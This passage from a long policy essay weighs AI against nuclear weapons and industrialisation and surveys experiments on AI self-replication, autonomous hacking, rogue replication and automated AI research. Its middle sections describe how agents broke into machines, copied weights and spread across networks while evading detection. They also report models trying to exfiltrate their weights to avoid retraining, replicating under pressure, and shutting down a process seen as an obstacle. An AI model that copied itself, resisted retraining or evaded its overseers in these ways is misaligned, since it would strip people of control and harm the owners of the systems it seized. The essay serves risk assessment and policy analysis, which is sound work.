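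Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations have to adopt the product and then rearrange their work around it. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

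They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. A tool for predicting sepsis from the American company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use to a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis.

They think the same caution protects people from AI that misunderstands or deceives them. Organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be taken out of use. They say nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. States never raced to build reactors with the disregard for safety they showed in building warheads, because a badly run reactor mostly hurts the country that has it.

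Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because whether a war will happen is not yet determined and so cannot be settled by observation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misaligned AI may be zero, as with the asteroid, and that research may be able to find out.

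That argument supports doing research, but it is a poor reason to wait. The astronomers had seven years to work with, whereas the AI Security Institute has warned that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it has begun.

Events since April 2025 have given the forecast mixed support. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson examined whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their reply that he agrees with them about jobs, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), he also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to over $20 billion in March 2026. That does not look like slow adoption, although companies may spend heavily on AI long before it changes how they work.

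Slow adoption does not slow down an attacker, which matters more for the comparison with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A criminal does not need an organization's approval to use AI, so Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence about misuse depends on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. They do not extend the point about adoption to AI that acts without people, but it applies there too, because an AI that copied itself onto a hospital's computers would not need the hospital to adopt it.

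### The industrial revolution as a comparison

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), prefers to compare AI with the industrial revolution rather than nuclear weapons. He was responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War, which declared the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic would not let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Ben Thompson had argued that no state would let a private company control something like the bomb.

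Patel accepts this about bombs, but he says a bomb does one thing, while AI is "closer to the process of industrialization itself". By Thompson's logic, governments in the industrial revolution could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any business that refused to obey. Free societies instead made rules for weapons and left the rest of industry in private hands, even though industry went on to produce aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable if a person carried them out. He would also forbid governments to build surveillance states with AI.

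He expects AI to be powerful enough to make up 99 per cent of the workforce, including soldiers, within twenty years. This is partly why he distrusts regulators. He argues that terms like "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could use them against any model that refused an illegal order. He says he would change his mind if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them. In that case, he would not want the organisation to be a private company. However, he expects there to be many competitors.

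The history he cites only partly supports him. States banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, but in 1993 they agreed to ban making and keeping them as well, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts possession of nuclear weapons. So industrial societies allowed factories but outlawed possession of their worst products. Doing the same with AI would mean separating its dangerous capabilities from its useful ones, which is hard if, as Klyman and Piliero say, the same model contains the chemistry for making both drugs and poisons.

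The industrial comparison shares a weakness with the nuclear one. People had to build, spread, improve and use industrial machinery, just as they do with warheads. Comparing AI to factories instead of bombs therefore doesn't answer the fear that AI may not need people, and Patel's own forecast is of an industrial revolution with hardly any workers.

Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, thinks nuclear weapons are the better parallel because of the brinkmanship, systemic risks and inadequate institutions of their early years. Amodei makes both comparisons, expecting AI to change policy the way the industrial revolution and later nuclear weapons changed geopolitics.

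### Regulating what people do with AI

If AI is a general-purpose technology, it makes sense to regulate it where people use it. Governments already have rules for bank loans, consumer products and weapons testing, and AI Frontiers proposes updating these instead of creating an IAEA for AI. It suggests learning from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Afina and Lewis also favor the FDA as a model, and for international work they would copy the UN's climate panel, which gathers evidence and has no inspectors.

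The FDA is an odd model for anyone who wants light rules, since nobody in the United States may sell a new drug without its approval. Kapoor and Narayanan are much warier of such powers. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on undemonstrated harms, restricts people not responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Restrictions on what AI companies may release can easily do all three.

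A cyberattack illustrates the difference between a rule on possession and a rule on use. Suppose a criminal, with an AI agent's help, finds a hospital's staff on social media, sends each a convincing email, gets a password from someone who is fooled, and locks the patient records until the hospital pays. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar phishing attack and point out that none of the separate tasks has to look malicious. A persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, and the model writing it has no way to distinguish the two.

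| | Rule on possession | Rule on use |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Having, selling or publishing the model without permission | Breaking into the hospital's computers, with any tool |
| Whom it burdens | Developers and all their honest customers | The attacker |
| When it takes effect | Before anyone attacks | When someone attacks or prepares to |
| How it fails | One copy leaks, or someone trains another model as good | Police cannot reach the attacker, or nobody can repair the damage |

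For nuclear weapons, restricting possession is clearly better than restricting use, because almost nobody has an honest use for one and a rule on use might be enforced only after a city had been destroyed. Restricting possession of a program that writes emails would be absurd. AI that can break into computers falls between these cases, because security staff need to find the same flaws that criminals look for.

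Governments have tried to restrict possession of information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed restricted use instead, covering only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to rely on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan fairly present both cases as warnings, though neither bomb instructions nor encryption can act without a reader or a user.

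States that cannot keep a technology from each other can also promise to limit its use. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi to renounce hacking to steal intellectual property, and they propose a similar one against using AI in influence operations. Such promises are easy to make and hard to enforce, but they do not require anyone to count copies of a program.

### Resilience

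Rules on use would do little to protect the hospital if the criminal lived abroad. So Narayanan and Kapoor mainly favor resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Filters would catch many of the emails, timely software updates would fix the flaws, and good backups would let the hospital recover without paying the ransom. Non-proliferation, they argue, depends on a single barrier and leaves everyone exposed once somebody gets past it. It might also add to the danger, because if most companies had to rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would affect every company that used it.

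The evidence for this view comes from the history of computer security. When worms began spreading through the internet, teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and improving how they sent out fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. Tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited most because they know their own systems best. This is evidence that a dangerous ability can be widespread without disaster. But those tools only found flaws, and a person still had to decide what to do with them.

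Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change to AI will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They say governments have done so little about this because resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order.

Suppose instead that no criminal is involved, and an AI agent pursuing some other task breaks into the hospital by itself. The rule on use would have no one to target, since nobody intended the attack, though a court might still hold the company running the agent responsible. Even that would be difficult if the agent had copied itself to machines where nobody was knowingly running it. The filters, updates and backups would work as before because they do not depend on anyone's motives, and they would reduce the number of computers an AI could copy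 itself to. If Yudkowsky were right, resilience would be the most useful of this camp's recommendations.

### Dangerous abilities inside a general-purpose technology

Some uses of a general-purpose technology can still be as dangerous as weapons. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that makes cars, micro scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. Thompson took this to mean that the nuclear analogy fits the weapon-like part of AI but not the rest, which seems right. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its general-purpose model Claude for a largely automated espionage campaign, as Nguyen recounts in *Scaling Intelligence* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

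Clark's solution is to find the abilities that nobody should sell and remove them. Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test what its models understood about nuclear technology. Removing an ability works best where the knowledge is narrow and few customers would miss it. It works much less well for computer security, because a model that cannot find flaws is also useless to defenders.

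The economics writer Noah Smith goes further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026). He argues that chatbots could only give advice, but agents are now reliable enough to carry out long tasks and may soon be able to organise an attack for anyone who asks. Americans are allowed to own a gun but not a tank with a working cannon, and he thinks agents will become more dangerous than either. He suspects the only reason governments have not treated agents as weapons is that nobody has yet done anything terrible with one.

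Smith also gives the best answer to his own question. A driver can kill a crowd of people with a car, yet governments let the public own cars because the economy depends on them. But governments also license drivers, register vehicles and set speed limits, so they regulate both the possession and the use of cars. Patel and AI Frontiers are right that AI as a whole should not be subject to the rules for bombs, but that does not settle how governments should treat the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

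### Whether people stay in control

AI's many uses also do not show that people will remain in control of it. Electricity and engines stayed under human control because they had no goals to pursue, not because they had many uses. In April 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued that policymakers were wrong to focus mainly on misuse of Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and should consider loss of control. This term means harm from AI systems that act in ways nobody intended and that people cannot stop. Having many uses may even make AI harder to control. A system built into hospitals, banks and power grids would be able to spread to more places, and its owners would be more reluctant to switch it off.

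Despite their paper's title, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that non-proliferation might be necessary if AI became an uncontrollable superintelligence. They also accept that this danger and those of a normal technology call for conflicting policies. Publishing model weights spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could let a superintelligence loose if it is not. They advise governments to encourage open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course, although a new policy could not recall weights already published.

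## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running without people

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, but the weights do nothing until they are run on a computer. At present a person usually finds the computer, installs the model and pays for the electricity. Yudkowsky's claim that AI would be harder to contain than a warhead depends partly on whether an AI system could do all this for itself.

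*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a strict definition of self-replication, under which the replica must include the weights, the program that turns the model into an agent, and the software both need to run. A copy that is deleted within hours would still meet this definition. The copies that matter are the ones that keep running and make more copies, and there is much stronger evidence that AI can copy itself than that the copies would last.

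### Worms and diseases

Software has spread without human decisions for decades. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Because of a design mistake, it copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked the files on hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian plant, also spread to computers far from the plant.

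People wrote and released all of these programs but did not choose each victim. For a successful worm, k, the average number of further copies each copy makes, is well above 1 at first. Yudkowsky's contrast with warheads therefore already held for a student's worm in 1988.

A worm of this kind can break in only by the methods its author wrote into it, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those methods exploit. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used about two months before the attack. The worm also contained an accidental off switch. Before spreading, it tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted much of the outbreak by registering that address.

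Infectious diseases are a more worrying benchmark, because some of them change as they spread. Smallpox spread for many centuries, but health workers had eradicated it by 1980, largely by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it. This was easier because smallpox caused a visible rash, infected only humans and changed so little that the same vaccine kept working. Influenza changes every year, and nobody has come close to eradicating it. An AI that could invent new ways to break into computers would be more like influenza, but it could change by reading about a newly discovered flaw and then using it, rather than by random mutation.

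### What a copy needs

To spread like this, an AI would have to obtain its weights, find computers and pay for or steal them, install a working copy, and keep anyone from removing it. People can intervene much more easily at some of these steps than at others.

| What the AI must do | Where people can intervene | The nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | A company can guard its own weights, but nobody can withdraw published ones | A thief must move a heavy, guarded object or, like Fuchs, settle for a description of it |
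| Obtain computers | Cloud companies can check who their customers are, and owners can repair security flaws | A country must build reactors or centrifuge plants |
| Pay for them | Banks and cloud companies can close accounts, unless the AI steals the computing time | A government must find the money for years |
| Install a working copy | Hardly anywhere, once the AI controls a suitable computer | Engineers must build the weapon or learn to maintain it |
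| Avoid removal | Owners can notice the traffic or the extra load and wipe the machine | A warhead cannot hide or move, and people do both for it |

AI differs most from nuclear weapons at the installation step. Even with the designs Khan stole, Pakistan took about eight years to get an enrichment plant fully working. In recent experiments, AI agents have installed working copies of a model in 30 to 60 minutes. People have a better chance of stopping an AI at the other steps, mostly because the computers it needs have owners who could intervene.

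AI models are also harder to spread than computer worms because they are much larger. The WannaCry worm took up less than four megabytes. One of the open-weight models in those experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 30,000 times as much, and needs two data-centre chips to run. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present.

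Some agents could copy themselves without copying any model weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular framework for running AI agents. The agent does its thinking with whatever model it connects to. It could copy those files almost anywhere in an instant, but each copy would need access to a model, often through an account that a company can close. This resembles the spread of bomb designs more than the spread of bombs, since a design is also easy to copy but useless without materials that its holder has to get elsewhere.

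### Copying on a prepared computer

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported the first well-known test in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. At Fudan University in Shanghai, they connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to software that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself and then did not intervene. Qwen produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Llama did so in five of ten. In one failed trial, the system treated another program as a possible obstacle and shut it down, but that program was running the system's own model, so the trial ended.

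The title claims more than the experiment can support. The weights were in the folder where the agent started work, and the machine had eight powerful chips, enough for two complete systems. The agent did not have to find a computer, pay for it or hide, so the trials tested little beyond installation. Pan and colleagues also describe a system that copied itself to avoid being shut down because they had added code ordering it to replicate whenever a shutdown signal arrived. They fairly present this as something a malicious person could do, which is different from an AI deciding to escape.

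The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the steps separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). It gave five advanced models tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is generous, because a model can meet it by succeeding about 7 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. A model trying to copy itself outside a test might get only one attempt before somebody noticed.

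Scores on AISI's replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that these abilities are improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

The Fudan group argued in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that testing the whole task was better than testing its parts. In that study, a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when it already had access to the target computer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, treats the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence that AI can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that it cannot. It finds that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and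 evading detection. That reading is sound, but both studies tested models now well behind the best, and two experiments from mid-2026 went considerably further.

### Breaking in as well

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, placed an agent on one machine and a website with a security flaw on another. The group tested whether the agent could find the flaw, take control of the second machine and then leave a working copy of a model there, along with the software that makes it an agent.

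| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 |

Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they did not replicate themselves. Their results are useful mainly as a forecast of what open-weight models will do once they are equally skilled. Leaving out refusals also makes the models' results look somewhat better, because the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs. However, rewording the request could get round a refusal.

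Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to the smaller Qwen model on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy then did the same to the Indian machine. Each machine had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

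Real targets would be harder to break into than the test websites, which each had one simple flaw and no layers of defence. The passwords that opened the rest of the machine were stored where the agent could find them, and the agent knew the name of its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding machines that an agent can reach and break into and that have suitable chips. Few servers on the internet have such chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

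Guan and colleagues built an agent closer to a real worm. It ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average it took control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average depth was five. Growing from one copy to about 20 in five generations corresponds very roughly to a k of 1.5.

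The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Older worms could not adapt in this way. Installing one repair protected a machine from WannaCry, but it would close only one of this worm's ways in. Owners would also have less time to install repairs, because an agent could start using a flaw within days of its announcement. Many organisations had still not installed the WannaCry repair two months after its release.

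These results also have limits. Guan and colleagues had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the worm's success rate is weak evidence of how many ordinary computers it could infect. Most small devices could not run the model, so the copies on them relied on infected machines with GPUs to run it. If defenders found and cleaned those machines, the other copies would have no model to use. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would very likely add one.

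### Powerful machines have watchful owners

To keep running on a new computer, a copy has to avoid being detected and removed. Air and colleagues list several signs that could reveal it, including large file transfers, network scanning and sudden increases in chip use. But companies that work with AI move large models around every day, and the agents in the experiments used several methods of transfer, so no single alarm would detect every copy. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that organisations take a median of ten days to notice an intruder. An agent that needs an hour to make a copy could make many in that time if it could find enough targets.

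An AI that copies itself faces a trade-off between ability and concealment. The most capable models need expensive machines, and people who pay for them tend to notice when something else is using them. Millions of routers and television boxes run for years unmonitored, but they are too weak to run a good model. Ordinary computer worms avoid this trade-off because they need almost no computing power.

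Even AI copies that escaped detection would still need people to run the power stations, repair the machines and make the chips. But those people would not have to know that the AI was there or agree to support it, whereas a nuclear arsenal depends on thousands of people who know what they are maintaining and could refuse to continue. The AI's dependence on people would be much less useful to a government trying to stop its spread, because switching off the computers or the electricity would also harm everyone who relies on them.

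### Small models on cheap devices

If small models become good enough, the trade-off will matter less. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that such models might be only months from being able to copy themselves across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices. The Express Tribune reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) that they chose these devices because their security is usually poor. No one could switch off all the copies from one central point.

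In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, Zhou and Freeman divided a model of 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes. It produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-word answer would take about an hour. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens (an invented figure) to set up its next copy would take three days. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. That would still be fast enough to matter, because twenty doublings turn one copy into a million, which would take two months at three days per doubling.

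Zhou and Freeman also tested the full cycle on eight cloud machines that simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was the only open-weight model to complete it, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two large simplifications in the test, both of which they acknowledge. The devices could be accessed without a login, and the model in charge ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it.

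Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. His objection to the eight-machine test is reasonable, because the underlying model never moved between machines. But the warning is a forecast and does not depend on that test being realistic. Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate is that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. Even then, a small model would have to get into devices that do require a login, and keep working while running so slowly that every mistake wastes a lot of time.

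### Copies that pay their own way

An AI could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". In its threat model, a population of agents acquires money and other resources, uses them to run more copies, and evades attempts to shut it down.

Such a population can grow only if its copies earn more than they cost to run. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a chip that can run the smaller Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earned twice its rent could support a second copy, and if every new copy did equally well, the population would keep doubling. A copy that earned even slightly less than its rent would stop running once its savings ran out, even if nobody found it.

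A skilled worker could easily earn that much, but there are reasons to doubt that many copies could do so for long. If anybody can download the model, honest companies can run it too, and competition between them should push the price of its work down towards the cost of the chips. The rogue copies would have to do the same work while hiding their identity. Fraud might pay better, but its victims complain to the police and to banks. Growth would also make the copies easier to detect. A million copies would need a million chips and between $9 billion and $18 billion a year, and cloud companies would probably want to know who was renting that many chips.

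Stealing computers removes much of this difficulty. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen computers costs its creator nothing for each new infection. The copies would then have to avoid detection by the computers' owners rather than by banks, which brings back the trade-off between powerful machines and neglected ones. A few copies on rented machines could also direct many weaker ones on stolen devices. Investigators could trace the payments to the rented machines, a lead they would not have with a worm that uses only stolen computers.

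According to AISI, the harm from a population like this could range from a minor annoyance, like an especially persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

### Whether an AI would try

All these experiments measure what an AI can do when someone tells it to copy itself. Air and colleagues distinguish this ability from propensity, which is whether the AI would try without being told to. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

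Other researchers have created conditions in which models try to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports another experiment, in which three copies of Claude with competing goals attacked one another with self-copying programs, though these did not contain the model.

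These studies show that current models can behave this way under particular conditions that the researchers created. They provide little evidence about how often such conditions arise by chance. A low rate would be only partly reassuring, because behavior that occurs in one run in a million would still occur quite often in models that millions of people use every day.

Whether an AI system tends to copy itself unprompted matters a good deal for loss of control but hardly at all for misuse, because a person can instruct it to. Air and colleagues gave one instruction in Canada, and the copies kept spreading without further instructions. A criminal could do the same, and the spread would then no longer depend on the criminal. Someone who wants to arm ten countries with nuclear weapons has to find willing people for each delivery, as Khan did.

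AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules while the measured ability of models to do it has risen quickly. Anthropic at first treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. A reasonable argument for these changes is that what a copy can do may matter more than whether a model can copy itself.

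### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether AI can spread without people by releasing a self-copying agent on a large closed network. This would come fairly close to the most direct test, releasing one on the internet, which nobody could lawfully or sensibly do. The researchers would plant no flaws in the network and give the agent no list of targets. The owners of the machines would install security fixes about as promptly as real owners do, and security staff would hunt for the copies. After some weeks, the researchers would count how many new copies each copy had set up before somebody removed it. If the average stayed above 1 despite the defenders' best efforts, AI could keep spreading without people. An average below 1 would be reassuring only about the models tested, because later models might do better. Claude's success rate in Palisade's experiment rose from 6 to 81 per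 cent in nine months.

The strongest evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and keep running without people would be a population of copies on the real internet that kept growing for months after the person who launched it had given up or gone to prison, despite a serious effort to remove it. One stray copy would prove little, because somebody might be paying to run it. Failing to find any copies would be weaker evidence that AI systems can't do this, since the most successful copies would be the hardest to find. But a large population would use a lot of electricity and computing time, and the people paying for it would eventually ask where it was going.

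## Whether AI systems can make more capable AI without people

AI that spreads by itself would be far more dangerous if it could also improve by itself, because defenders would otherwise improve while its copies stayed the same. Nuclear weapons became more than 3,000 times as powerful in sixteen years, but people designed and tested every new one. Harari and Raskin think AI is different because it can make better AI. AI companies now publish a lot of evidence on how much of the work of improving AI still needs people.

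A developer can make a more capable model by using more compute to train it, or by finding better methods and data that produce more capability from the same compute. Researchers call the second kind of gain algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders usually guess.

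In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured this progress by putting many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues assumed a fall of only threefold a year when they designed their treaty.

Algorithmic progress is also the kind of progress AI could most easily make alone. An AI could design, train and test a new model entirely inside a data centre. A computer program can help design a bomb, but people have to build and explode it to find out whether the design works.

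### What AI does and what people do

To improve a model, somebody has to buy the chips, decide what to investigate, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and choose which changes go into the next model.

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

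OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

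People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half needed a person to step in at least once while the agents were working.

### Research that comes with a score

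AI does best at research when a test can measure success automatically. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a small training program, which must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

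Anthropic also gave agents an open research question, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

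The largest test of this kind concerned alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public tests measured the results. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve their results.

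The contest was somewhat unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours to produce a method in one go. The agents also worked only on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. Still, the contest is good evidence that people may have little more to contribute once they have chosen a problem and a test.

### Research that has no score

AI is much worse at judging whether a research proposal is worth pursuing than at tasks that can be scored automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, and most models did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would have agreed 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol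 scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their greater general ability had not brought better judgment of proposals.

The test is small, and each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. The experts agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues reached 77 per cent agreement by keeping only the cases in which the experts felt confident and their scores were far apart. People may be better than AI at choosing research, but they are not very good at it either.

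AI is improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. In 127 cases when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

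Poor judgment may slow automated research without stopping it. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, an automated laboratory could waste many experiments on bad ideas and still advance, provided it had enough compute.

Bad judgment is more dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents may produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor people notice, even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. A company would then believe that its next model was safe when it was not. Researchers can tell fairly quickly from test scores whether a model has become more capable, but they have no equally quick way to tell whether it has become safer, so automation will probably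 speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Checking the work also takes time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do 5 per cent of the work at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Anthropic has found that its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and it now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs as well. A company that wants to go faster will be tempted to hand over more of the checking to AI. People might then lose control of AI research through a series of sensible decisions to save time.

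### How much faster research has become

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. According to Scientific American, when Anthropic published its article in June, Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

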